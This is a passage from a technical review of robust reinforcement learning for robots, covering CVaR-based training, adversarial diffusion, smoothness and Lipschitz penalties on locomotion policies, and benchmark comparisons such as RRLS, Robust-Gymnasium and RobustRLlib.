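| Soft, rough ground and altered feet, policies still walking after 60 s | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Parameters beyond the training ranges, successful episodes | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
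| Real robot on a 6 cm gym mat | All policies fell | Some succeeded | All succeeded |

The springs are a good test because none of the methods included them in training. Each has a stiffness of 250 Nm per radian, so its torque exceeds the networks' limit of 50 Nm once the joint moves more than 0.2 radians (11°) from its starting position. The policies still walked, but at less than half the commanded speed. The softer ground and the altered feet were also new to all three methods.

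The results come from few policies, and domain randomisation was already slow in the unchanged simulator, so a better-tuned version of it might have done better. On the real robot, all three methods followed commands about equally well on the laboratory's ordinary floor, but the advantage appeared on the mat.

Some assumptions about the robot remain. Cha and colleagues randomised delays of up to 10 milliseconds separately in all three methods. They also applied forces to the robot's body but no turning moments, because they assumed the simulator's errors in the moments would be negligible.

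### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Training can give more weight to episodes that happen to go badly, instead of adding disturbances. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Suppose a robot gets a return of 100 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the other 5%, where it falls immediately. Its average return is 95. At α = 0.1, falls make up half of the worst tenth of episodes, so the CVaR is 50.

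CVaR also has a form with an opponent:

CVaR = min over ξ of E[ ξZ ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Z is the return of an episode, and ξ is the factor by which the opponent changes the episode's probability. At α = 0.1, the opponent can make any episode up to ten times as likely. In the example, it raises the probability of a fall from 5% to 50%, which again gives 50.

EPOpt, described earlier, trains on the worst 10% of episodes across simulators with different parameters. With a single simulator, the bad episodes have to come from random starting states, random actions or noise in the dynamics. If the robot never slips in the simulator, reweighting the episodes can't make slipping more likely. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed start and a deterministic policy, all episodes are the same, so CVaR equals the ordinary return.

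Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, connect this measure to changed dynamics through the *value function range*, the difference between the values of the best and worst states. Suppose a disturbance changes the next state with probability at most δ. The expected value of the next state then falls by at most δ times the range. Adding up the discounted steps gives

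loss ≤ γδ (max V − min V) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and a range of 50, the loss is at most about 5. But if a heavier mass changes every next state slightly in a deterministic simulator, δ is 1 and the limit rises to a useless 4,950. As with KL divergence, the size of each change doesn't matter.

The worst value over all states is hard to estimate, so Ying and colleagues replace it first with the CVaR of the value over starting states and then with the CVaR of whole-episode returns. Their algorithm, CPPO, maximises the average return while keeping this CVaR above a threshold. The threshold follows the worst episodes of the previous training round, so it rises as the policy improves. These replacements make the method practical but weaken its link to the bound, because the most dangerous states may never occur at the start of an episode or during training.

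CPPO had the highest average return on all five of Ying and colleagues' MuJoCo tasks before any disturbance. On the hopper, it averaged 3,145, compared with 2,726 for ordinary PPO. With altered masses, it did especially well on the hopper and swimmer. Two algorithms that had learned poorly also lost little return when the masses changed, which Ying and colleagues attribute to those algorithms' small value range. A small range can therefore simply mean that the robot is bad at the task.

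Later tests did not consistently reproduce CPPO's advantage. In a 2025 study by Foffano and colleagues, CPPO scored lower than PPO on the unaltered hopper (2,596 compared with 2,999) and half cheetah, but higher on the walker.

### Generating bad episodes with a learned model

Bad episodes may be rare in the simulator, so waiting for them wastes data. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, generate them with a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic example by removing a little noise at a time. Here each example is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Their algorithm, AD-RRL, repeats four steps:

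1. Run the current policy in the unaltered simulator and store the results.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce similar sequences, and train a second network to predict their returns.
3. Generate new sequences from real starting states. At each of the N noise-removal steps, shift the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return.
4. Train the policy on the generated sequences.

The shift in step 3 is √(2 ln(1/α)/N) standard deviations long, which is 0.21 for α = 0.1 and N = 100. The gradient of the predicted return determines the shift's direction but not its length. Foffano and colleagues choose this length to keep sequences from becoming more than 1/α times as likely, as in the definition of CVaR. According to their formula, however, the limit for a single noise-removal step holds exactly at the centre of the shifted distribution, and more extreme samples can exceed it.

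They trained on five MuJoCo tasks for 1.5 million steps each, then changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. They report that AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most of these tests. It also did well on the unchanged tasks. On the walker it scored 4,358, compared with 3,489 for PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it builds on. PolyGRAD was slightly ahead on the hopper, with 3,347 compared with 3,280.

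The comparison with other robust methods is less convincing. M2TD3, which trains for the worst case over a chosen set of parameters, scored only 362 on the unaltered hopper, so it had barely learned the task. PolyGRAD is a more informative baseline because it shares most of AD-RRL's design.

AD-RRL's performance also dropped under extreme changes on some tasks. Foffano and colleagues suspect that the model generates sequences that are difficult but still plausible under the training dynamics, and so rarely produces the sequences that would occur under very different physics. A learned model's errors can resemble new dynamics, but nothing ensures that they resemble the real robot's dynamics.

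*RobustRLlib* includes several related methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings. RAMBO trains its model of the dynamics to lower the policy's return while still fitting the recordings. ROMB, from 2025, trains several models and prepares the policy for the most harmful of their predictions. PLR-PVL searches a group of generative models for bad but plausible futures. In all three, the recordings limit how far the modelled dynamics can depart from the nominal ones. Sparse data therefore leave more room for harmful predictions, whether or not the real robot will differ from the recordings in that way.

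### What the user still has to choose

| Method | Main settings | Values in the studies | Disturbances it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-robust training | Opponent's probability or share of the action, α | 0.1 | Effects that the motors could not produce |
| Maximum-entropy training | Weight of the entropy bonus, or a preset level of randomness | A large weight | Those that random actions don't prepare the policy for |
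| Random forces | A range for each direction of movement | 7 to 13 ranges, tuned on the real arm | Lasting errors |
| Random networks in torque space | Limits on torque and force, range of delays | 50 Nm, 80 N, 10 ms | Longer delays, turning moments on the body |
| CVaR constraint | Share of bad episodes and a threshold | Threshold adjusted during training | Events that never happen in the simulator |
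| Adversarial diffusion | Share of bad episodes, α | Chosen before training | Sequences that the model considers implausible |

The torque and force limits are the easiest to relate to a real machine. A force of 80 N is about the weight of 8 kg, so a limit of 80 N covers the weight of one of the 3 kg batteries that Cha and colleagues added to TOCABI. In action-robust training, an engineer can convert α into extra mass for a simple system such as the rail, but for a legged robot the result depends on its posture and on which feet touch the ground. The share of bad episodes in CVaR cannot be converted this way, because the same 10% may include many falls in a noisy simulator and none in a deterministic one.

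## Do policies that react smoothly to the state transfer better to real robots?

The state-conservative penalty acts on the value function. Other penalties act on the policy and limit how much the action changes when the state changes slightly. Roboticists call a policy with this property smooth. Both kinds of penalty make a neural network less sensitive to its input, but they can have opposite effects on the policy.

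In the earlier example of the robot on the beam, the value is 10 − (x + a)². If the robot always corrects a fixed multiple k of its displacement x, then a = −kx and the value becomes 10 − (1 − k)²x². The table gives the absolute values of the two slopes for a robot 1 cm from the middle.

| Policy | Slope of the action | Slope of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Never corrects (k = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Corrects half (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
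| Corrects fully (k = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrects twice too much (k = 2) | 2 | 2 |

The value penalty is lowest for full correction and the action penalty for none, so they agree only that the robot shouldn't overcorrect.

### When a gentle reaction helps

Delay is one reason to prefer a gentler policy. Suppose a push moves the robot 1 cm off the middle, and each correction takes effect one step late. A policy that corrects the whole offset would return the robot to the middle in one step if there were no delay. With the delay, the robot's successive positions are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1 cm, and it keeps swinging. If the policy corrects only half the offset, the positions are 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25 cm, and the swing dies out.

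Motor lag is another reason smooth policies can transfer better. Suppose a motor closes half the gap between its torque and the commanded torque in each step. If the command stays at 1 Nm, the torque rises from zero to 0.97 Nm in five steps. If the command alternates between +1 and −1 Nm, the torque ends up alternating between about +0.33 and −0.33 Nm. A simulator with instant motors would deliver the full torque in both cases, so its error is much larger for the jittery policy. Smoothing can therefore reduce the disturbance itself by keeping the robot to movements that the simulator predicts well.

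A gentle reaction can also be too weak. If wind pushes the robot 1 cm sideways in every step, the robot drifts until its correction matches the push, which happens 1/k cm from the middle. This distance is 2 cm for k = 0.5 and 10 cm for k = 0.1. If the edge is 5 cm from the middle, the robot with k = 0.1 falls off after seven steps. Smoothing should therefore help most against delays and slow motors, and may do harm when the robot has to resist a lasting force.

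### Penalties designed for false readings

The best-known penalty of this kind had a different purpose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study an opponent who falsifies the robot's readings by replacing the true state s with any ŝ in a small box B(s). They prove that the loss of value in any state is at most

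2 ( 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ) r_max · max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and D_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions assign to any set of actions. For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of r_max is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy can lose at most 100, so the bound is informative only if D_TV is less than about 0.005. The bound gives a reason to penalise the difference between the distributions, but it is a poor estimate of the actual loss.

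The penalty itself, the *state-adversarial regulariser*, is easiest to read for a policy that draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ. For each state it equals

½ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖² / σ²

The slope of this expression is zero at s, so the search for the worst ŝ can't start there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues either add random noise to the search or compute an upper limit on how far the network's output can move within the box.

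Zhang, Chen and colleagues added the penalty to PPO and tested it against five kinds of attack on the readings. On a simulated humanoid, the reward rose from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack and from 5,271 to 6,624 without any attack. These results don't show that the humanoid could cope with a heavier leg, and the researchers write that robust MDPs are better suited to changes in mass or length.

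They also prove that under such attacks there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. A policy with memory can do better because it can compare a suspicious reading with earlier ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore train a recurrent policy in alternation with a second network that learns to produce the most harmful readings. They call this method ATLA, and *ATLA-SA* adds the state-adversarial regulariser. The table shows rewards for the simulated half cheetah. For each method they trained 21 policies and report the one with median robustness.

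| Method | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with the regulariser | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA-SA | 6,157 | 4,806 |

The negative reward means the attack made the robot run backwards. The regulariser prevented this, but without memory and a trained opponent it also halved the normal reward. On the hopper, the largest weight tested gave a reward of 1,436 without any attack, compared with 3,705 at a better setting.

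*RORL*, by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), smooths both the policy and the critic. It learns from a fixed set of recordings and searches for the worst neighbour of each recorded state. One penalty limits how much the action distribution changes between the two states, and another limits how much Q changes for the same action. Unlike SC-SAC, RORL trains the critic to have smaller slopes, which could make it overestimate the value of dangerous states near a ledge. To counter this, Yang and colleagues give more weight to neighbours whose value the critic overestimates, and for unfamiliar states and actions they lower the value by the amount of disagreement among ten critics.

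They then removed each part in turn and attacked the readings of a simulated walker. The deduction for disagreement mattered most. Policy smoothing was also important, especially under strong attacks. Value smoothing mattered least, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the ten critics already in use. This ranking applies to false readings and could be quite different for changed dynamics. *RobustRLlib* also classes ATLA-SA and RORL as defences against altered observations.

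### Smoothness on real machines

Robotics researchers had their own reason to smooth policies, since jittery commands waste power and wear out motors. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) introduced CAPS, which penalises differences between successive actions and between the actions for a state and a random nearby state. On a real quadcopter, it cut power consumption by almost 80%. SR²L, from the same period, used the worst nearby state instead of a random one. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) points out that the two CAPS penalties ignore the size of the action. A rotor that always runs at full thrust would incur no penalty.

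The form now common on humanoids comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its steepness never exceeds some constant. Their training maximises

J(π) − λ E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² ]

The penalty, weighted by λ, is the squared gradient with respect to the state of the log-probability of the action taken. For the bell-curve policy with a fixed σ and a single action, the average penalty in a state is the squared slope of the mean divided by σ². The state-adversarial regulariser also grows with this ratio when the box is small, but it depends only on the worst direction.

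On the beam with σ = 0.5 cm, the penalty is 4λ for full correction and λ for half correction. Raising σ to 1 cm also reduces the penalty for full correction to λ. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the actions more random, which does not help a robot that executes the mean action after training.

Chen, He and colleagues start from a hard limit on the gradient in every state, but checking every state is infeasible, so they penalise its average over the states visited in training. Despite its name, the method therefore doesn't enforce a constraint, and a policy can still react very sharply in rare states, such as the moment before a fall. This may help, since the robot needs to react strongly there.

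They trained three policies for each setting and measured *action jitter*, the third derivative of the commanded joint positions over time. The return depends on how well the simulated humanoid follows velocity commands.

| Smoothing method | Action jitter | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter on the actions | 7.86 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 26.56 |
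| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.001 | 3.69 | 26.32 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.005 | 2.10 | 23.92 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

At the weight Chen, He and colleagues chose, λ = 0.002, the penalty reduced jitter by 92% and return by about 10%. Judging a policy by smoothness alone can be misleading. The policy in the last row has the least jitter in the table, but its joints moved at only a quarter of the speed reached with λ = 0.002, and the researchers call its behaviour sluggish.

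The penalty also has to cover all of the policy's inputs. The policies received a history of past observations, and penalising only the slope with respect to the latest one left more than twice as much jitter (7.16) as penalising the slope with respect to the whole history.

They then ran policies on four humanoids: two Fourier models, a Unitree H1 and the smaller Berkeley Humanoid. The robots walked on smooth, soft and rough ground for 10 seconds at a time. Jitter hardly changed with the surface; on the H1, for example, it was 1.11 on smooth ground, 1.18 on soft and 1.20 on rough. Videos show robots recovering from pushes. But they report no hardware results for a policy trained without the penalty, and training also used domain randomisation and a method that adapts to the robot's dynamics during use. The trials therefore show that smooth policies can transfer, but not how much the smoothness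 contributed.

Chen, He and colleagues moved the smoothed policies from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo, a simulator with somewhat different physics, and the policies kept returns of 21.74 to 26.50. This test also lacks a comparison with the unsmoothed policies, which would have shown directly whether the penalty protects against changed dynamics.

### Limiting the weights instead

In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) control the policy's steepness through the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, whose largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. *Spectral normalisation* divides the matrix by this value, so the layer can't stretch an input by a factor of more than 1. The usual activation functions don't stretch their inputs either, so the whole network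 has a slope of at most 1. A designer can scale the result to allow a steeper policy.

This limit holds in every state, including those not seen in training. Training also used less graphics memory than with the gradient penalty (12.08 GB compared with 18.98 GB), because the program no longer has to compute the gradient of a gradient.

However, normalisation can restrict the network much more than the limit requires. Suppose a network has two layers and two inputs. The first layer multiplies the inputs by 3 and 0.5, and the second multiplies the results by 0.5 and 2, so the network's slopes are 1.5 and 1. Normalisation divides the first layer by 3 and the second by 2, which reduces the slopes to 0.25 and 0.17, although the limit would allow 1. This happens because each layer is normalised separately, even though the two layers stretch different inputs most. Shin and colleagues found that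 a policy with too tight a limit failed to learn.

Unlike most others, Shin and colleagues' hardware trials included a policy without any smoothing, and it failed to walk on the humanoid TOCABI. Spectral normalisation produced the smoothest motion but followed commands less accurately. (The results label the tracking error "task return", so lower is better.) That failure is good evidence that a policy with unrestrained jitter may not transfer at all, even with domain randomisation, which they also used. It doesn't show that a smoother policy tolerates a heavier load or a slippery floor.

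Both methods treat all directions alike. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) criticises earlier humanoid work for this, and says that work mainly aimed to reduce oscillation. A humanoid may need to react sharply to a forward lean and hardly at all to a wobbling wrist. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* trains an extra network to adjust the limit from state to state, so the robot can react strongly when it has to.

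Limiting the slope also deals with only part of the problem. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues) traces fluctuating actions to both noisy observations and a policy that isn't smooth, and builds a noise filter into the policy network.

### The penalty among other aids

Later work combines the gradient penalty with many other techniques. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses it on the Noetix N2, a humanoid 1.2 m tall that weighs 33 kg. The robot has no camera, so it has to cross stairs, slopes and loose obstacles by feel. It completed the 100-metre obstacle course at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games.

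The hardware tests were unusually thorough, with 20 trials for each method, terrain and level of difficulty. Shen and colleagues removed two parts of their method, one at a time: a network that reconstructs hidden quantities, such as friction and payload, from recent readings, and a reward for moving like recorded demonstrations. The full method had the highest success rates, and removing the reconstruction did the most damage. But they never removed the gradient penalty, so the tests don't show whether adding it helps. The robot's success could also have come from other parts of the training, which included a separate smoothness reward, random pushes of up to 300 N, and random changes of up to 5 kg in body mass and 20% in motor strength.

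In one ablation, the policy was trained without demonstrations but with both the penalty on the policy's slope and the smoothness reward. On difficult terrain, the real robot still oscillated markedly, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles. The penalty doesn't ensure smooth motion, because the robot's movement also depends on its contacts with the ground.

There is less hardware evidence for the value penalties, but the Unitree A1 trials described earlier compared policies with and without the regulariser on the same robot. The TOCABI trials come closest to that design for action smoothness. A useful next test would be to train policies with and without the penalty, add weight or delay to the real robot, and measure how well each policy still does its task.

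### Explicit limits for arms and legs

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) constrain the robot's movement instead of the network's slope. Their method, DeCap, limits four physical quantities much more tightly in the arms than in the legs and waist. For example, joint acceleration can reach 20 rad/s² in the arms but 600 rad/s² in the lower body, which has to absorb shocks from the ground.

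In training, a policy that comes close to a limit risks losing all its future rewards. The risk begins at 70% of the limit and grows according to

p_max ( 1 − (1 − u)² )

where u rises from 0 at 70% of the limit to 1 at the limit itself, and p_max is 0.5 for the arms. The arms' limit on *action rate*, the speed at which the commanded joint angles change, is 5 rad/s. At 4.25 rad/s, u is 0.5 and the risk is 37.5% per step. Beyond the limit it rises further, up to 100%.

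The next table gives simulation results for the Unitree G1 humanoid, averaged over three policies per method. The first method includes some smoothing, through a simple reward for small changes in the action.

| Method | Arm action rate | Leg and waist action rate | Velocity-tracking return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothness reward | 4.57 | 11.99 | 39.02 |
| Stronger smoothness rewards | 1.72 | 5.92 | 36.02 |
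| Gradient penalty | 1.76 | 8.75 | 30.73 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 | 35.00 |

The gradient penalty worked about as well as the stronger smoothness rewards for the arms but less well for the legs, and it had the lowest return in the table. It did better in the results of Chen, He and colleagues, where it reduced jitter more than smoothness rewards did, at nearly the same return. Differences in the robot, the rewards and the strength of the penalty could all explain the disagreement. The low return in the table is hard to reconcile with the average velocity error, which was 0.28 m/s for both the gradient penalty and the weak smoothness reward.

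Panchal and colleagues compared DeCap on the real G1 with the stronger smoothness rewards and with an earlier constraint method that uses the same limits for the whole body, but they did not test the gradient-penalty policy there. The arms' action rate fell from 0.25 rad/s with smoothness rewards to 0.10 rad/s with DeCap, while the lower body's stayed about the same (1.04 and 1.03). In three walks each on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes, the robot's wrist rotated 18–33% less with DeCap than with smoothness rewards. This steadiness is useful for a robot that carries a camera or a tray, but the results don't measure how often the robot fell or how well it followed commands.

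A test with a 1.2 kg weight on the right hand comes closer to testing changed dynamics, because Panchal and colleagues describe the load as outside the training conditions. With DeCap, the robot completed every run without help, but with a comparison policy, an operator had to step in to keep it stable. The comparison policies were also trained to move smoothly, so the result favours explicit limits over other ways of smoothing but doesn't show how an unsmoothed policy would have handled the weight.

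Tighter control made the robot less responsive here too. A steeper rise in the risk near the limits cut violations of the arms' action-rate limit from 0.12% to 0.02% of steps in simulation, but increased the velocity error from 0.30 to 0.38 m/s. When the risk began at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training broke down, and the error rose to 0.40 m/s while the robot violated its limits more often than before.

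## What do shared benchmarks show about robust methods?

The tests described so far don't show whether SC-SAC is more robust than the uncertainty set regulariser, or whether either is more robust than well-chosen domain randomisation. Kuang et al. and Zhang et al. used different tasks, disturbances and scores, and there is no way to convert one result into the other.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, complain that researchers often test robust policies in one-off environments that can be narrow or overfitted to the new algorithm. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts studies by what changed in their tests and by whether the policy kept learning after the change. Some studies changed the dynamics and others changed only the state in which an episode starts, so "robustness" may mean different things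 in different papers.

Results for the same algorithm can also differ between studies. The worst-case method M2TD3 barely learned the hopper task in tests by Foffano and colleagues, but it had the best worst-case score on the hopper in a 2024 benchmark. Shared benchmarks reduce such differences by fixing the tasks, disturbances and scoring in advance.

### Choosing a score

Measuring a policy's worst-case score requires a search for the worst case, which the search may not find. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), a medical application, trains a new opponent against each finished policy for 2,000 updates. The score is only an upper estimate of the policy's true worst case, because a better opponent might do more harm. A policy can look robust because its opponent learned badly. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial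 Importance Sampling* (2026) reduces this risk by testing each policy against a large population of opponents.

Testing a policy on a grid of parameter values requires no opponent, but it can miss a bad combination between two grid points. Random error also makes the lowest score on a grid too low. Suppose a grid has 1,000 settings, from ten values for each of three parameters, and a policy's true return is 3,000 in all of them. If each measured average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 100, the lowest of the 1,000 averages will be about 2,680. Running more episodes per setting reduces this error.

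Random variation between training runs is hard to average out because each extra sample requires a full run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues showing that average scores from a few runs can mislead. It recommends reporting interval estimates, as well as tail measures such as CVaR where safety matters.

The score under a disturbance and the drop in score it causes can also rank policies differently. If policy A scores 90 on the normal robot and 60 with a heavy leg, and policy B scores 70 and 58, A is the better choice for the heavy-legged robot. But A loses 30 points to the disturbance and B loses only 12, so A's higher score with the heavy leg comes from having learned the task better.

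### Three earlier benchmarks

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, which Zhang and colleagues later used to test their regulariser. The suite adds difficulties such as delays, noise, faulty sensors and altered bodies to simulated robots. At the easy level, for example, actions and readings each arrive three steps late, and a sensor occasionally sticks or drops out. At this level, each difficulty alone left performance close to the best possible. The table shows how D4PG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, performed when the difficulties were combined.

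| Difficulties | Pole swing-up | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The levels are not equally hard for all robots. At the easy level, the humanoid has a joint damping of 0.6 to 0.8, while the listed default is 0.1. D4PG also trained with the difficulties present, so the table measures how well it learns under them, not how well a trained policy handles changes it did not see in training. In a separate test, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG without any difficulties and then altered one physical parameter at a time. Many of these changes made the policy fail completely, but the researchers did not test any robust algorithms.

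*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compares robust algorithms on simulated MuJoCo robots. Its benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, varies up to three masses or friction values and evaluates each policy over a uniform grid of these values. All the algorithms build on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy, and each trained for five million steps with ten seeds. The next table gives scores averaged over five tasks, scaled so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

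| Method | Worst case | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opponent that applies forces (RARL) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Opponent that alters actions (NR-MDP) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

For both worst-case and average performance, the highest scores came from methods trained for that measure. NR-MDP, the noisy version of the method by Tessler and colleagues, had a lower worst-case score than ordinary TD3 on all five tasks, although they had found that it beat their own baseline on most robots.

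The comparison favours domain randomisation and M2TD3, because both trained on the parameters that the grid varies, while the two methods with opponents trained against forces and altered actions. The hopper's grid is also a poor test of methods that train only on the normal robot, such as TD3, because it leaves that robot out. The torso's normal mass is 3.53, but the grid only covers masses from 0.1 to 3.0.

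Some of the differences between algorithms are smaller than the noise. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, the scores of TD3 and M2TD3 differ by 1, with spreads of 2.27 and 3.32 respectively. If these spreads are standard deviations over the ten seeds, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3.

The main limitation for state-space regularisation is the choice of methods. Zouitine and colleagues left out algorithms that use only the nominal model, a class that includes SC-SAC. They argue that these algorithms perform worse because they can't learn from altered dynamics, but they don't test this claim.

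Robust-Gymnasium is broader, with over 60 tasks and disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the environment. Gu and colleagues distinguish tests where the disturbance was present during training from those where it appears only afterwards. Only the second kind resembles an unforeseen disturbance. With PPO on the half cheetah, random noise in the observations or actions reduced performance more when training had not included it.

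The Robust-Gymnasium paper concludes that current algorithms often fall short even when only one part of the process is disturbed. However, its tests of robust algorithms under altered environments covered four tasks and included the disturbance in training, so they provide little evidence about zero-shot transfer. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as new, with limited adoption.

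### The main comparison in RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, includes 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. By its developers' count, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium each tested four robust algorithms. RobustRLlib has 273 disturbed settings: 220 for the main comparison, 44 for separate kinds of disturbance and nine for tests that include combined disturbances.

The developers usually train each algorithm on the normal task with five seeds, apart from any disturbances that belong to the method itself. They then freeze the final policy and run it for 20 episodes in each setting. To compare tasks, they convert the average return R into a score

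S = 100 (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

with the same two reference returns for all algorithms. On the hopper, a random policy's return of −20 counts as 0 and an expert's return of 3,234 as 100, so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

The main comparison covers 14 robust algorithms and all six standard ones. Half the settings are for online algorithms, which learn by acting in a simulator, and half are for offline algorithms, which learn from fixed recordings. Nearly all of them alter the dynamics, for example by changing gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction. For the hopper, walker and half cheetah, the four levels of difficulty are changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction.

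Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest disturbance level and 5.1 points higher at the strongest. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew.

The robust group's lead over the standard group shrank by 5.2 points between the mildest and strongest disturbances. This is surprising because, if robust training mainly reduced the damage from a disturbance, the lead should at first grow as disturbances get stronger. Many policies may fail under severe disturbances however they were trained, which would bring the scores closer together. Part of the lead may also have existed before any disturbance, as with policy A in the earlier example.

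The levels are uneven. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a point with its motors at 40%, 20% and 10% of their normal strength on the first three levels, but at 200% on the fourth, which may well be easier than the third. The mix of algorithms also differs between the two groups, with six of the 14 robust algorithms learning online, compared with two of the six standard ones.

Comparing each robust algorithm with the standard algorithm it builds on avoids most of these problems. The table gives the average gain in points, with a 95% interval that reflects differences between training runs.

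| What the robust method changes | Gain over its own base algorithm | Algorithms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule, online | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Training environment, online | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Learning rule, offline | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
| Training data, offline | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
| Generated futures, offline | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

Most of the apparent advantage of the three methods with generated futures came from IQL, the offline algorithm on which they all build. They scored 9.8 points above the average of the six standard algorithms, but only 2.5 above IQL itself.

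The two online groups' gains are too close to rank. The intervals also cover only random variation between training runs for these particular algorithms and tasks. Each group has only two or three algorithms, and another of the same kind could easily do much better or worse.

Unequal training time makes the gain of 5.5 less convincing. Two of the three algorithms behind it, ATLA and ATLA-SA, train against an opponent that falsifies the robot's readings. Their policies trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO, the algorithm they build on, trained for 2 million. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which could help it detect a lasting change such as a weak motor. The developers kept the official settings and point out that the original ATLA study used the same budgets. The results are therefore comparable with the older ones, but they don't separate the effect of the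 opponent from the effects of extra training and memory.

The gain of 6.6 is fairer in terms of training time, because the two methods behind it, soft actor-critic with domain randomisation and PPO with an opponent that applies forces, trained for as many steps as their base algorithms. But the randomised version had a different advantage on the hopper, walker and half cheetah. It trained with random changes of up to 10% in gravity, body shape and motor strength, the same three factors that the tests changed. The mildest tests changed them by 10%, the limit of the training range. The stronger tests show how far a policy can extrapolate beyond that range, but not how well it handles a factor that wasn't varied in training.

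### Which disturbances does each method resist?

The 44 settings that test disturbances separately consist of 22 changes to the hopper, each applied once for online algorithms and once for offline ones. Among the online algorithms, randomised soft actor-critic did best when the dynamics changed or signals arrived late, while ATLA-SA did best when the readings or actions were disturbed.

The developers conclude that the disturbance a method is designed for does not reliably predict which disturbances it handles well. Two of these four results did match the design, since domain randomisation is meant for changed dynamics and ATLA-SA for false readings. The other two are more surprising, because ATLA-SA's opponent never altered an action and randomised soft actor-critic was never trained with delays. The best offline algorithm also varied with the kind of disturbance.

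The result for delays is some evidence that a randomised family can prepare a policy for a disturbance outside that family, but the delays were short, at most 16 milliseconds, or two control steps. Algorithms based on soft actor-critic generally scored higher than those based on PPO on the MuJoCo walking tasks, so part of the lead may come from the base algorithm. All these tests used the hopper, so the ranking could differ on another robot.

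The developers tested combined disturbances, taken from earlier robotics projects, on ATLA-SA and RORL, which they considered the strongest online and offline algorithms, respectively. The hopper had altered friction, masses and motor strength, as well as noisy torques, commands delayed by one or two steps, and pushes of 119 N. A simulated arm that pushes an object had altered dynamics, noisy readings, an irregular control rate and a displaced goal.

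Together, the disturbances reduced both algorithms' scores to less than half of normal. On both tasks, changed dynamics lowered scores more than any other single kind of disturbance. The second most harmful kind was delay for the hopper, which lowered the score by about two-thirds, and the displaced goal for the arm, which lowered it by a quarter.

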